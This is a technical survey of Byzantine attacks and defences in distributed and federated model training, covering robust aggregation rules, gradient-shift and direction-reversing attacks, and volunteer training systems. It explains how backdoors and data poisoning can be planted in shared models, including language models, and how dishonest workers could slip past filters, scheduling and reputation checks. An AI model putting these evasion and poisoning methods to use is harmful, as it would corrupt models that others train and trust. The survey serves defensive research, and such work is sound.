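All three robust rules did worse than the plain average, which dilutes a small shift. If 24% of the workers shift a value by 1.5σ, the average moves by only 0.36σ. Krum applies one worker's gradient unchanged, so it may apply the full shift. Bulyan can increase the attackers' share of the gradients, because its first stage selects gradients with Krum. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, it keeps 27 gradients, and if these include all 12 false ones, the attackers' share rises from 24% to 44%. The model trained with Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of the workers were attackers.

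The plain average is still unsafe, because a single large false value can control it. Baruch and colleagues note that one malicious worker could send such a value, in case the server uses no defence, while the others send small shifts.

The experiments fit the theory only loosely. Under Baruch and colleagues' formula, 12 false workers among 51 can control the median only if their shift is no more than about 0.6σ. The tests used larger shifts, 1σ on CIFAR-10 and 1.5σ on MNIST, which still did damage. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the submission did not specify whether the 12 false workers knew the other workers' data, which matters because the paper claims the attack works without that knowledge.

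The attack contradicts the assumption that only gradients far from the honest ones do harm. It does not refute Krum's theorem, which holds only if the honest gradients are accurate enough. For 51 workers, 12 of which send false gradients, the 2017 proof requires the noise in the honest gradients to be less than about a twenty-third of the true gradient's length. Another reviewer similarly said that honest gradients may vary too much for robust statistics to work, and wanted the paper to examine this more closely. According to the NeurIPS summary of the reviews, the defences may still be robust in the setting their inventors designed them for.

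DRACO's server compares gradients computed from the same examples, so a gradient with even a tiny shift loses the vote. The defence does not assume that harmful gradients lie far from the honest ones. Baruch and colleagues claimed that all existing defences make this assumption. A reviewer cited DRACO as a counterexample and asked whether their attack would break it.

Other researchers look for rules that limit the total error across all parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule with strong limits on this error whose running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data it processes. In experiments, the rule neutralized many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

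### Turning the update around

Baruch and colleagues chose their shift without considering the direction of the true gradient. In *Fall of Empires* (2019), Xie, Koyejo and Gupta designed false gradients that make the server apply a gradient F pointing away from the true gradient g, so that each step raises the error. The attackers aim to make the inner product ⟨g, E[F]⟩ negative.

A limit on the distance between F and g does not prevent this. Suppose g is 0.1 for some parameter, and a rule guarantees that F lies within 0.2 of it. F can still be −0.1, which has the opposite sign. The danger is greatest late in training, when g is small relative to the limit.

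To defeat the median, attackers must send false values that all lie on the side opposite to the true gradient. Xie and colleagues give an example in which three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which came from an honest worker but has the opposite sign to the honest average.

In the worst case, when there is one fewer false worker than honest ones, the median is the honest value nearest to the false ones. Xie and colleagues proved that the median's expected value then has the wrong sign whenever the true gradient for each parameter is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest workers. With 13 honest workers and 12 false ones, that limit is 0.29σ. The theorem holds for any distribution of noise. If the noise is normal, the lowest of 13 values is on average about 1.7σ below the mean,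 so the median's expected value has the wrong sign for true gradients up to about 1.7σ.

Against Krum, attackers must do the opposite and send small false gradients, because large ones get a high score. In a second example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each false value has two identical neighbours and two honest ones close by, so its score is 0.0244, lower than the best honest score of 0.0304, for the value 0. Krum therefore selects −0.1, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

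Xie and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. After the model had made some progress, they replaced 12 workers with false ones to test the median and 11 to test Krum. The false workers sent the average of the honest workers' gradients multiplied by a negative number. Training with the median failed whether that number was −0.1 or −10, and it also stalled when the false workers sent only zeros. Krum failed at −0.1, −0.5 and −1 but withstood −10.

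The last result explains why earlier tests had found Krum safe. Blanchard and colleagues had also sent gradients pointing the wrong way, but made them long. Similarly, Xie and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels in Yin and colleagues' tests produced false values on both sides of the honest ones, so their effects on the median largely canceled out.

Xie and colleagues argue that researchers should define Byzantine tolerance by the sign of the inner product, because earlier guarantees limited only distance. Krum's formal guarantee, however, already concerned direction. Its weakness is that it requires very little noise. For 25 workers with 11 false, the noise must be less than about a fifty-ninth of the gradient's length. Xie and colleagues' attack is also more demanding than Baruch and colleagues', since it was tested with almost as many false workers as honest ones.

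### Backdoors that leave accuracy intact

An operator who watches the model's accuracy would notice all of these attacks, even without knowing which workers were responsible, but could miss a backdoor.

Much of the research on backdoors concerns federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on data that never leaves their devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of users. They train it for many steps on their own data and return the result, and the server averages the changes. These changes are pseudo-gradients, so the same attacks are relevant to volunteer training over slow links.

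In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed that one participant can replace the shared model with their own. The attack uses the same weakness that lets one false gradient control the plain average. Near the end of training, honest users barely change the model, so the sum of their changes is close to zero. An attacker who multiplies their own change by the number of participants gets almost exactly the model they want. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The replacement was as accurate as the original on ordinary inputs but gave the attacker's chosen answer on others, such as classifying green cars as frogs.

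This attack depends on a very large update, so the server can largely stop it by shortening any update above a certain length and adding a little noise. But a backdoor can also fit within the normal variation among honest updates. In another test by Baruch and colleagues, 12 of 51 workers trained the model to give a fixed wrong answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of an image. They kept every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest average. On MNIST, the backdoor worked on nearly every marked image under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 81% to 95% of marked images, but ordinary accuracy fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%. When the server simply averaged the updates, the backdoor worked on only 7% of marked CIFAR-10 images.

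Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, chose inputs that are rare but look ordinary. The attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks in one test, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative in another. Because other users have few or no such examples, their honest updates don't correct the false association. When honest users held half of these examples, correctly labelled, the backdoor was weaker but still fairly effective. Wang and colleagues found that the attacks worked if 0.5% to 1% of users were malicious, and that even an attacker who rarely took part could succeed if training went on long enough.

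When the attacker could send any update and kept it short, the backdoor passed all five defences that Wang and colleagues tried: a limit on length, added noise, Krum, multi-Krum and a version of the geometric median. Krum could even strengthen the backdoor, because if the server picks the attacker's update, it discards all the honest ones, and the attacker replaces the model without having to enlarge the update. An attacker who could only change the training data was less successful. Krum blocked this attack in both tasks for which Wang and colleagues describe the outcome, and multi-Krum blocked it for photographs but not for tweets.

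A limit on average error cannot rule out backdoors, because the average weights each input by how often it occurs. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a model that gets every triggered input wrong has an error rate at most 0.0001 percentage points higher than a clean model. A test set of 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of containing any triggered inputs.

The guarantees about direction have the same gap. Suppose the server applies F = g + b, where g is the true gradient and b is a change perpendicular to g that builds the backdoor. Then ⟨F, g⟩ = ‖g‖², as if b were absent. The model improves on ordinary inputs at every step while the backdoor grows. In a model with millions of parameters, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to g.

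Checking the finished model is also difficult. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network differs anywhere from the correct function is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They also constructed backdoors so rare that a gradient-based search would almost certainly miss them. These are worst-case results and do not show that every practical backdoor escapes detection. Wang and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a network can be backdoored if small changes to its inputs can make it give wrong answers, as they can with most neural networks.

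Stricter filtering harms honest users with unusual data. When Wang and colleagues gave some of the Southwest photographs, correctly labelled, to ten honest users, Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum selected one only when several of these users took part in the same round. In a separate test with 90 honest users, one had 588 extra photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept out the attacker but also rejected this user's updates, and the finished model recognized WOW planes poorly. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor.

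The server can apply such filters only if it sees individual updates. To protect users' privacy, some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This rules out Krum and the median, much as the partial sums in a ring all-reduce do.

### Retests on language models

Both attacks from 2019 became standard tests. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for research on robust training, includes them, and *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses both to test a defence for compressed gradients. By then, attackers faced newer defences, some of which used momentum to smooth each worker's gradients over many steps.

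The original experiments used small image classifiers, and those on backdoors also used word-prediction and sentiment models of a type that language models have since replaced. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) tested the Fall of Empires attack on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, while 16 participants trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The server used a trimmed mean. Four false participants did almost no more damage than two, but six made the results noticeably worse. The participants estimated gradients by measuring how small random changes to the model affected its error, so the result may not apply to training with ordinary gradients.

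*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tested a new defence on larger models, Qwen-2.5 with about 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with about 1.2 billion. The participants trained them to sort texts by topic, such as news articles into world, sports, business and science. In both studies, the models had learned language before the attack began. Training a model from scratch gives an attacker far more steps in which to act, and neither study measured what a small, repeated shift would do over a run that long.

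## From 2020: memory of past gradients, and the limit set by differing data

A worker that shifts its gradient by one standard deviation looks ordinary at any single step. Over many steps it stands out, because its shift always points the same way, while honest noise does not. With Krum, Bulyan, the median or the trimmed mean, the server cannot detect this pattern, because it combines each step's gradients and then discards them.

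### Why one step is not enough

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that rules without memory can leave an error that further training cannot remove. To see why, suppose that in one run all workers are honest but have noisy data. At every step, each worker has a one-in-ten chance of computing a gradient of 10 for some parameter and otherwise computes 0, so the true gradient is 1. In another run, honest workers always compute 0, so the true gradient is 0, but a tenth of the workers are dishonest and always send 10.

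In both runs, about 10% of the values the server receives are tens and the rest are zeros. A server that ignores who sent what cannot tell the runs apart, even after a million steps, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. But a server that keeps a record for each worker can tell them apart after perhaps a hundred steps, because by then every worker's average in the first run is close to 1, while in the second most workers average exactly 0 and the false ones exactly 10.

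The theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if the workers swapped names at each step. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the final error exceeds the lowest possible one by at least a constant times

δσ²/μ

Here δ is the share of false workers, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients (their average squared distance from the true gradient), and μ measures how steeply the error rises around its minimum. Larger batches reduce σ² and therefore the damage, but training for more steps does not. This is a worst-case result, so a given run may suffer less damage.

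Small biases do so much harm because they accumulate faster than noise. Over 10,000 steps, a constant shift of 0.1σ per step adds up to 1,000σ, while independent noise of size σ adds up to only about 100σ because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, known as worker momentum:

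mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ

Here gₜ is the worker's new gradient, mₜ₋₁ is the average it sent at the previous step, and β is a number slightly below 1. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. If the noise at different steps is independent, averaging reduces its standard deviation from σ to about 0.23σ with β = 0.9, and to 0.07σ with β = 0.99. A false worker that keeps its shift at 1σ is then more than four of these smaller standard deviations from the honest mean with β = 0.9, and 14 with β = 0.99, so a robust rule can limit its influence much more tightly.

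Attackers can respond by shrinking their shift to fit the narrower spread, so momentum reduces the harm they do at each step but does not prevent it. In the theory, β moves closer to 1 and the learning rate falls as the planned run gets longer, which leaves attackers less and less room. Apart from constants, the average squared length of the true gradient over T steps is then at most

√( (σ²/T) × (1/n + δ) )

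With 100 workers, the bracketed term is 0.01 if all are honest and 0.11 if ten are Byzantine. The run with ten Byzantine workers therefore needs about 11 times as many steps for the same guarantee, but the remaining error still shrinks toward zero.

### Centered clipping

The server still needs a rule for combining the running averages. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centered clipping, in which the server starts from a guess v and limits how far each worker can pull it:

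new v = v + (1/n) × sum of (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The vector xᵢ is what worker i sent, and τ is the clipping radius. If xᵢ lies within τ of the guess v, the server uses the full difference between them. If xᵢ lies further away, the server shortens the difference to length τ but keeps its direction. The table applies the formula to the five values from the earlier examples, with a starting point of 1.0 and a radius of 0.5.

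| Value sent | Difference from 1.0 | Difference after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −50 | −51 | −0.5 |

The clipped differences add up to −0.3. A fifth of this is −0.06, so the result is 0.94, while the honest average is 1.05. Whatever the false worker sends, the result stays between 0.94 and 1.14.

By default, the server starts from the result of the previous step, so it also has a memory. It can repeat the calculation from the new v, although one pass was often enough in the experiments. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of workers, whereas Krum compares every pair. Other researchers later adapted the rule to training without a server.

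The proof covers only runs in which at most 10% of the workers are false, and its error bound is loose. At 10%, the bound allows a squared error 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten these constants, so the evidence that the rule works in practice comes mostly from their experiments. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them false, or 11 in the Fall of Empires attack. Momentum generally improved all the rules they tried, and centered clipping did best in almost every test. Against both of the 2019 attacks, centered clipping came very close to the accuracy of a run without attackers.

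Medians and Krum can fail even when every worker is honest, because they favour typical gradients and can ignore what the model should learn from rare examples. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 16 honest workers, each processing one image at a time from a version of MNIST in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on, halving each time. Krum, the median and the geometric median reached only about 75% accuracy, because the model learned just the two most common digits. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem. Larger batches would reduce it, since each would contain a mixture of digits, but language tasks also tend to produce gradients with rare, extreme values.

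### Records and new identities

These methods assume that the server is honest and that the same workers are Byzantine throughout the run. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different workers can be Byzantine at every step, the negative result about memoryless rules applies to all methods. They suggest registering participants in advance to prevent Sybil attacks.

An honest worker who joins an open run partway through has few past gradients to average, so its momentum differs from that of established workers, and the server has to tolerate the difference. An attacker who keeps rejoining under new names can pass off its malicious updates as a newcomer's.

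One response is to make newcomers earn their influence. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives each participant a reputation between 0 and 1. After each round, at least three evaluators vote on whether the participant's update improved the model's accuracy on a public set of test examples. The reputation is the share of these outcomes that were good, with the counts of good and bad outcomes both multiplied by 0.95 every round so that older outcomes matter less. Updates from participants with higher reputations get more weight. New identities start at 0.5 and must wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate the averaging or take part in the most important votes.

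Such a record reacts slowly to a change of behaviour. A participant with a long perfect history has a good count of about 20 and a bad count of 0. After one harmful round the counts are 19 and 1, so its reputation is still 0.95. The weighted average alone doesn't stop a very large false update, so the system also relies on participants to vote on each new model before adopting it.

In a test with 1,000 machines, 20% of the participants were false and the model reached 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, within half a percentage point of a method whose trusted server holds its own reference data. When 300 Sybil machines attacked, 84.2% of the decisions about new models were correct. Jia and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with checkable answers, such as classifying images, and note that generative models would need a different way of judging updates.

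### Honest workers with unusual data

Remembering past gradients doesn't help when honest workers differ consistently. Suppose nine workers always send 0 and a tenth always sends 10. The correct average is 0 if the tenth is an attacker, but 1 if it is honest and the only worker with texts in some rare language. The server receives the same messages in both cases, however long it waits. An answer of 0 ignores the rare language, an answer of 1 lets the attacker succeed, and anything in between is wrong in both cases.

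Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a lower bound. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between each honest worker's true gradient and the average of all of them. For every training method, there are honest workers and data for which the finished model x satisfies

E‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ constant × δζ²

The left side is the expected squared length of the honest workers' average gradient at x, which would be zero at the best model. More training does not lower the bound, because more computation cannot supply the missing information. Cutting the share of false workers from 20% to 5% lowers the bound to a quarter of its value.

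The bound is zero if honest workers have the same kind of data. An operator who owns the training set can arrange this by giving each worker random samples from it, but this doesn't work when contributors train on private data. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that training can still reach the best model despite mild differences in data, if the model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once. All honest gradients then approach zero, so false ones stand out. It is uncertain whether language models come close enough to this condition, since even very large ones don't predict their training text perfectly.

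An attacker can exploit differences between workers' data without sending anything that looks false. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker, so its data count several times over. They tested the attack on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and gave each honest worker images of only some digits. The last column shows the effect of their remedy, bucketing.

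| Server's rule | Accuracy under the mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% |

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

In bucketing, the server averages the vectors from random groups of workers and applies a robust rule to those averages, much as Chen, Su and Xu did with the geometric median. Averaging over groups of s reduces the variance by a factor of s, but each false vector still spoils its group's average. If five of 25 workers send false vectors, they can spoil five of 13 groups when the groups have two members, but five of nine, a majority, when the groups have three. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore recommend groups of two. With suitable group sizes, Krum and the geometric median achieve the best possible dependence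 on δ and ζ², up to constant factors.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, objected that an unlucky draw can make bucketing much worse than its average performance. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself:

yᵢ = (1/(n − f)) × sum of the n − f vectors closest to xᵢ

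For the five values above and f = 1, each honest value becomes the average of the four honest ones, 1.05. The false value becomes the average of −50, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which is −11.75. The median of the five new values is 1.05, the same as the honest average, while the median of the original values was 1.0.

Allouah and colleagues measure a rule by a number κ, defined so that the squared distance between its result and the honest average is never more than κ times the variance of the honest vectors. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For Krum, the median and the geometric median, κ stays around 1 or higher even if only one worker in a thousand is false. Mixing lowers κ to at most

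8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

With f = 10 and n = 1,000, the first factor is about 0.08. The error therefore shrinks as the share of false workers shrinks, which the lower bound allows. Like Krum, mixing requires the server to hold every worker's full vector and compare all pairs.

Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and data split very unevenly among the workers. The table shows the lowest result across five attacks, using the highest accuracy reached during training under each attack. Without Byzantine workers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

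| Server's rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Bucketing does far worse here than in the earlier table, partly because Allouah and colleagues used stronger attacks. Their four rules do not include centered clipping, which did best in the bucketing experiments. Even with mixing, the attacks lowered accuracy by at least 19 percentage points on an easy task, and the theory does not predict how much of that loss was unavoidable.

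### False data in place of false gradients

A contributor can also follow the training procedure exactly but use false data. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that under certain conditions this attack is as powerful as sending arbitrary gradients, even though the gradient must come from a real calculation.

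The setting is personalized federated learning, in which every user trains a personal model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one. If an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients that settle down over time, some dataset also brings it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The reverse is also true. The proof requires each user's error function to be convex (bowl-shaped), a constant learning rate and suitable penalties. It also requires that users who supply enough honest data get the personal model they want, whatever the others do.

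The construction starts from the value g at which the false gradients settle. The attacker works out which personal model would produce g honestly. If the penalty is λ times the squared distance between the two models, that model is

target − g/(2λ)

The attacker then labels many examples with this model's answers. Honest training on these examples reproduces the model, which in turn produces g. In a test on MNIST, 2,000 crafted images were enough to steer the shared model despite ten honest users with 6,000 images each. Penalizing the plain distance instead of its square limits the length of each user's gradient, much as clipping does. The corresponding gradient attack failed against that version.

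Deep neural networks generally do not meet these conditions, because many different sets of parameters can give the same answers. Farhadkhani and colleagues extend the result only to training the last layer while the others stay fixed, so the result does not prove that false text can do everything false gradients can when a language model trains from scratch. It does show that correct computation does not make a contribution harmless, since an attacker can use false data, reveal the whole dataset, and prove that every calculation was right.

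### How many attackers are realistic?

Many of these experiments assume that a fifth or more of the workers are dishonest. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) called such numbers unrealistic for federated learning in commercial products. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. To send false updates, the attacker has to break into each phone and stay undetected. The paper put the realistic share at no more than 0.01% for attackers who send false updates and 0.1% for those who only supply false data.

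At these levels, the model usually kept training even with plain averaging. On a set of handwritten characters, false data lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and false updates lowered it to 73.4%. Simple defences prevented most of this ten-point loss. For example, the server can shorten any update above a fixed length, which is centered clipping with a starting point of zero. Even when 1% of users were malicious, the defences Shejwalkar and colleagues tested usually kept the loss below one percentage point.

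These results are consistent with the proof that one worker can control a plain average. The server picked at most 50 users per round in these tests, so if 0.01% of a very large population is malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Honest users can repair the damage between attacks.

Little of this carries over to open runs. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already prevented Sybil attacks, and argue that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. Contributors to an open run own their machines, so they can change the software without breaking into anything. In the 330-machine run that Avraham and colleagues describe, one machine is 0.3% of the total, 30 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false updates. In a pipeline, that machine is an even larger share of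 the workers that hold the same stage. If all 330 machines were honest, an attacker could exceed the 10% limit in the proof for centered clipping by adding 37 identities.

The objection is stronger for a consortium of known institutions bound by contracts, where Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely. They studied only attacks on overall accuracy, so their results are not evidence that simple defences stop backdoors.

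### Compressed updates and pseudo-gradients

The experiments on momentum, clipping, bucketing and mixing used small image classifiers whose workers exchanged information at every step. Robust averaging is harder in language-model runs over slow links. Many of these runs use DiLoCo, in which workers take many local training steps before exchanging pseudo-gradients. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), more local steps make the workers' models drift further apart. Honest pseudo-gradients then differ more, which makes malicious ones harder to detect.

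Infrequent exchanges also leave fewer past updates to average. A run of 10,000 steps with an exchange every 100 steps has only 100 exchanges. Momentum with β = 0.9 would average over about ten of them, or 1,000 training steps, during which the model may have changed considerably.

Top-k compression, in which each worker sends only the largest entries of its update, creates another difficulty. If fewer than half the workers send a value for some parameter and the server counts the missing values as zeros, the median is zero, even if all workers are honest. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) combines DiLoCo with this kind of compression. In one version, each worker keeps its own momentum, as Karimireddy and colleagues recommend, but the next step is a plain average, which does not protect against Byzantine workers.

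*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a safeguard for training runs that outsiders can join. Before averaging, the software divides each compressed update by its length, so a contributor gains nothing by sending huge numbers. It then keeps only the sign of each entry in the average, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount.

This limits one attacker fairly well but still allows small shifts. Ignoring compression, suppose a model has a million parameters and nine honest contributors each send 0.001 for every parameter, which gives each update a length of 1. To reverse a parameter's direction, a tenth contributor must send a value below −0.009, and an update of length 1 can do this for about 12,000 parameters, or just over 1%. In practice honest contributors disagree, so many averages lie closer to zero and the attacker can reverse more parameters.

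*MAGNET* (2026) proposes weighting each pseudo-gradient by its sender's results in evaluations recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Low weights reduce the influence of poor contributors, but because the result is still a weighted sum, a large enough false update can control it.

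## From 2020: volunteer training built for machines that drop out

The systems that made volunteer training practical use plain averages because their designers were working on the more immediate problem of machines dropping out when owners switch them off or home connections fail. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, expected 5% to 20% of volunteers' machines to fail at least once on an ordinary day. Even at 5%, a run with 1,000 machines would have a failure about every half hour.

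Max Ryabinin, of the Russian technology company Yandex, and various co-authors published three systems that keep training when machines drop out. A group in Switzerland and the Netherlands published a fourth in 2025. All four have mechanisms to recover when a machine stops replying, but none of the mechanisms described below checks whether a reply is correct.

### Leaving out silent machines

Ryabinin and Gusev called their system Learning@home. The same project produced the software library Hivemind, which the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) dates to April 2020. Learning@home builds each layer of a model from many small networks, called experts, which volunteers host on their own machines. For each input, a selection network picks a few experts, and the layer's output is a weighted average of their outputs.

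Volunteers come and go, so the machines list their experts in a distributed hash table, a directory split among them, rather than in a central list that would soon be out of date. Every machine regularly announces its experts there with the current time, to show that they are still available, and also saves a copy of their parameters. If an expert doesn't reply in time, the machine that asked leaves it out of the average and rescales the other weights so they still add up to 1. If a volunteer leaves for good, another can download the saved parameters and take over its experts.

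Ryabinin and Gusev tested the method on a small language model with 256 experts, each of which failed to answer one request in ten. The model trained successfully, and the missing answers improved its results. Ryabinin and Gusev suggest that these failures kept the model from memorizing its small training text.

*Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) addressed ordinary data parallelism, in which one missing worker stalls the all-reduce for everyone. In simulations with 512 to 1,024 workers, restarting the all-reduce after each failure became impractical once each worker had a 0.5% chance of failing. At that rate, the chance that all 1,024 workers succeed is 0.995^1024, or about 0.6%, so the group would need around 170 attempts on average.

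Moshpit SGD therefore averages in small groups. A group of 32 succeeds 85% of the time at the same failure rate, and if it fails, only its members miss a round. The workers then regroup with different partners. For example, nine workers can form three groups of three, and in the second round each new group takes one member from each old group. After two rounds without failures, all nine hold the exact average of the original values.

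In a practical test, 66 processors on three continents trained ALBERT-large, a language model with 18 million parameters. All were on cheap rented machines that providers could reclaim at any time, and the number active varied between 30 and 66. Training was still 1.5 times faster than on a conventional eight-processor server, which cost more per hour to rent.

### Sending work around a missing machine

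A pipeline is more fragile than data parallelism, because no batch can get through if one stage is missing. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) gave each stage to several interchangeable workers with the same layers and parameters. Programs called trainers send each microbatch (part of a batch) through one worker per stage. For each stage, they choose the worker that has spent the least total time on earlier requests, so a worker twice as fast gets twice as many microbatches.

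If a worker doesn't respond, the trainer sends the microbatch to another worker in the same stage. It also bans the unresponsive worker until that worker next announces itself in the shared directory, which happens every few minutes. Workers can move from an underused stage to an overloaded one after downloading the new stage's parameters from workers already there. Training continues as long as at least one trainer is running and every stage has at least one worker.

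Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on 400 interruptible cloud machines for roughly four weeks. It learned about as well per step as the same model trained conventionally on 128 more powerful processors. They also simulated 32 hours of the run using its record of machines joining and leaving. The system processed 96% as much data as the best possible arrangement when workers could change stages, and 83% when they could not.

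*Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) objected that SWARM wastes work if a machine crashes during the backward pass, because the microbatch has to start again from the first stage, although the SWARM paper claims that workers can resend gradients to a replacement. In the system Blagoev, Cox and colleagues built, each microbatch carries a list of the machines it has passed through, and each machine reports when it has finished. If a report is missing, machines along the list check their neighbours until they find the gap. The last live machine before the gap sends its activations to a replacement, and the backward pass resumes from the gradient stored on the live machine after the gap.

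The system also chooses routes differently. Each machine sends the machines in the previous stage the time needed for the rest of the route, and each sender picks the fastest option. In tests with 18 simulated machines of unequal capacity, each with a 10% chance of crashing or rejoining at every step, the new system averaged 2.5 minutes per microbatch, compared with 4.5 for SWARM. SWARM's times had a standard deviation of 4.1 minutes. With equal machines and no crashes, the new system was slightly slower than SWARM.

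Data centres have begun to use similar methods because restarting the whole job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, becomes too slow in very large runs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that at this scale Meta's training would fail every 18 minutes and take ten minutes to restart. They take only the affected replica offline and let the others continue. The returning replica copies its state from its peers and contributes zeros to the gradient exchange until it has caught up. This method raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

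### What false values do to each mechanism

Ryabinin and Gusev warned in 2020 that volunteers might be malicious. They wrote that a single expert returning wrong outputs or gradients could spoil the whole network's output and damage neighbouring experts through the backward pass. They expected some protection because each expert handles only a small share of the inputs. They also suggested ignoring outliers, but cautioned that this could have harmful side effects. The rest of the comparison below is inferred from the published designs, not from experiments.

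In *Go With The Flow*, a machine that has done no work on a microbatch can satisfy the timeout by reporting that it has finished. The authenticated links between machines only prove which machine sent the report.

Averaging the outputs of whichever experts reply works well when some experts crash. Suppose four experts have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their correct outputs are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The weighted average is 1.02. If the second expert doesn't reply, the other three weights are rescaled and the average is 0.94. If the second expert sends 100 instead, the average is 30.66.

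The small groups in Moshpit SGD limit the damage from a crash but not from a false value. Suppose the nine workers in the earlier example should all hold 1.0, but one sends 91. After the first round, the average in its group is 31. In the second round, every new group includes one member of that group, so all nine workers end up with 11. If the same worker had crashed instead, its two partners would have missed a round and the remaining workers would all still hold 1.0. A dishonest worker can also falsify the averaging itself. Each member of a group averages one portion of the group's numbers and sends the result to its partners, so it can send them a false average even if its own contribution was honest.

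SWARM's scheduling sends more work to workers that skip the computation. Suppose a stage has four workers, and three of them compute honestly, taking one second per microbatch. The fourth sends back made-up numbers after a tenth of a second. Because the trainers divide the work in proportion to speed, the fourth worker receives ten of every 13 microbatches, or 77% of the stage's data.

In *Go With The Flow*, a machine can attract work through false reports, even without replying quickly. If it understates the cost of its route, the machines before it will choose it over others. New machines also report their own capacity, and an elected leader assigns the one with the highest figure to the stage with the least spare capacity, so an attacker who exaggerates would get a place there.

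Rerouting after a crash can increase the damage a dishonest worker does. If a stage has two workers and the honest one disconnects, every microbatch passes through the dishonest one.

Newcomers in Moshpit SGD and SWARM download the current parameters from a worker already in the run. This is safe if machines fail only by stopping, because any machine still running has a correct copy. But a dishonest worker can send altered parameters. The newcomer then computes honestly from the wrong starting point and may pass the altered copy on to others. SWARM's workers average only their gradients, so the error in the newcomer's parameters remains. Moshpit SGD's workers average their parameters, which shrinks the newcomer's error but spreads it to everyone else.

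Honest workers in the same SWARM stage should have identical parameters, so a newcomer could download several copies and compare them. This comparison helps only if most of the copies come from honest machines, which is uncertain when one party can join under many identities.

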